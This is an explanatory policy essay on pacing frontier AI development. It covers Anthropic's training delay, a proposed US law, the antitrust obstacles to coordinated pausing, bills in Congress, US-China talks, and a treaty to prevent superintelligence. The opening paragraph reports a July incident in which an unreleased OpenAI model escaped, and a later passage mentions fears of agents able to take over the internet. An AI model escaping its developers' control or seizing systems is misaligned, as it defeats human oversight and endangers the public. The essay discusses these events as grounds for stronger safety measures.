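The July escape shows why outsiders need to see what happens before a model is released. OpenAI says in its safety policy that if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, it will stop development until it has better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the escape might have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

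### What Anthropic did in November

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, that no incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

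As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. A pause in public releases would not limit this kind of internal deployment.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, reports a model in which the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The two judgements are compatible because six weeks may matter a lot to a company's competitive position, but Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods while the training run waits, so overall progress is delayed by much less.

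According to the same model, the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic continued it as AI took over more of the research. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delay grows because each new AI model starts helping to build its successor two weeks later.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying training. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would now use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose such a trick. A third pointed to the transfer of staff as a real sacrifice. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic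 let them publish what its computers did during those weeks.

### The law Amodei wants

In the same essay, Amodei outlined a law that would make several of these measures compulsory. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The government could block a dangerous model at any of the three stages, including training. If a new model had much greater capabilities, developers could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days.

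Lifland supports the assessments, tests and evaluators. He expects bitter arguments over which models to block, because the science of measuring risk is immature, but he would still rather let the government decide than trust companies to judge their own work. He estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of most white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

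Amodei says little about international agreements. Lifland expects making AI safe to take longer than the American lead allows, so he thinks China would have to slow down too. The American pause he favours would help persuade China to do so, because such a sacrifice would show that the United States was serious.

The two also disagree about what form the limit should take. Amodei prefers a safety gate, which would stop models that reach certain capabilities unless safety has improved to match. Lifland and his colleagues prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, the kind of input limit that Leicht thinks companies could game. Each side is right about the other's weakness, because a regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge whether a model is safe, but the number of chips is a poor guide to safety.

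### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI has moved towards pacing AI development but insists that governments should decide the pace. In June 2026, the day before Anthropic called for a way to pause, OpenAI published a report arguing that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). When it endorsed the July petition, OpenAI said that progress might at some point become so fast that the world would need to slow it, and offered to help build the tools to do so. This is a weaker commitment than Anthropic's waiting period because OpenAI did not say when that point would come.

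Meta is divided. Its chief scientist signed the petition, but on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web. Days earlier, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had supported a letter arguing that publishing models' weights makes AI safer. A shared limit is hard to keep if one rich company rejects it, and nobody can recall published weights.

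Leicht reports that Zuckerberg has suggested moving some of Meta's computing power from research to running models for customers. That would slow research without any appeal to catastrophic risk. It would also suit Meta commercially if the company is better at distributing mediocre products than at making breakthroughs, as Leicht suggests cynics might say.

### Why companies can't simply agree

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI could be extremely dangerous. Grace (2026) asks in *An easy coordination problem?* why they can't talk to one another and agree to slow down. One reason is that such an agreement might be illegal.

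Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, without considering whether the companies had good reasons. A promise between competitors not to train or release certain models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

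*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies this law to a scheme from *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023). Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops training and deploying it. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models, and all of them wait until adequate safeguards are in place. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause.

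| Arrangement | What happens | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing contract | Companies promise one another to pause after a failed test | Considerable, and a court might condemn it automatically |
| Shared auditor | Each company promises the same auditor to pause if its own model or a rival's fails | Uncertain, but lower if the auditor is independent and the tests are objective |
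| Legal requirement | The law orders companies to pause | None |

Companies that use the shared auditor have a possible defence. Courts have declined to automatically condemn some agreements that competitors needed in order to offer a product at all, such as sports teams' agreements on the rules of the game. An AI company might argue that powerful models need common safety rules in the same way, but no court has decided whether that comparison is valid.

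Even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI, and start helping it, could raise antitrust problems. Felstead thinks OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but the rival would have to accept its help, and a court might treat that as an illegal agreement. Favorable guidance from the Justice Department would reduce the legal risk but not remove it, because state governments and private companies can also sue.

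Antitrust law may prevent Anthropic and OpenAI from agreeing to delay their next models, but each can lawfully delay its own. The law is therefore a good answer to Grace's question but a poor one to Sinofsky's. A government-imposed limit is the surest way to restrain the companies together.

### Bills in Congress and talks with China

The US government has already slowed some releases. Nolan reports that in the two months before the petition, officials forced OpenAI to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Nolan describes this as a period of few rules and little transparency. Leicht expects alarmed politicians with no better plan to act just as bluntly, by closing a laboratory or banning new models. He thinks technological optimists should therefore welcome a well-designed pacing policy.

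Congress had passed no law regulating frontier AI by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
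- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to combining a limit, a check and a penalty. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so they would not apply until mid-2028 even if it became law in January 2027. In September 2026, Amodei feared that agents capable of taking over the internet might be 6 to 12 months away. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes a strong law more likely, but a bill would normally still need President Trump's signature.

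Talks with China have produced less. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Neither country has accepted a limit on training, internal deployment or release.

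The AI Futures Project has suggested that it may be sensible to start with domestic rules, although its most ambitious plan begins with an international agreement. Domestic rules would let the United States try out inspections before asking China to accept them.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposing that the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids progress towards superintelligence until it is safe, which might take decades. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems for purposes such as driving.

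The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, released in early 2025. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone who owned chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored building. The H100 is a powerful Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

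Under the treaty, governments would find existing chips through company records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. A country that cheated would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and eventually perhaps action to disrupt its project. On paper, the treaty therefore has all three parts of an effective agreement.

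Verification gets harder as computing power grows. Suppose inspectors can account for 95% of the world's AI chips. If total computing power quadruples and they still find 95%, the missing 5% equals a fifth of the original amount. Scher and colleagues also say that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, not their share of the total.

Better methods make the problem worse. Each year, developers have needed about a third as many operations as the year before to reach a given level of capability. At that rate, a little over four years from now, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²², few enough that nobody would have to approve or monitor it. A group with 16 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations today. After two years of improved methods, the same group could produce an equally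 capable model in about 80 days.

For this reason the treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They think governments could enforce this ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview researchers and check that permitted training used only approved methods. But a single good idea can improve AI more than years of gradual progress, and ideas are much easier to hide than data centers.

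Scher and colleagues also concede that the world would give up useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections might leak secrets, and the United States would surrender its technological lead. They acknowledge that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that racing carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a company that succeeded might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

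The most serious drawback is the lost benefits, since Bostrom's argument is strongest against delays as long as a halt lasting decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short. Governments could lift the ban earlier if alignment proved easier than Scher and colleagues expect.

The proposal may also be becoming outdated. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone trains a model that can automate much of AI research. If such a model already exists, they say, inspectors would have to control how people use it as well as which new models people train, which would be more intrusive. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the use of AI to build its successors had already begun to speed up progress across the industry.

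Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet want such a treaty, and suggest building up to it in stages. The early stages would involve transparency and trust-building measures, similar to the incident channel the United States and China have announced.
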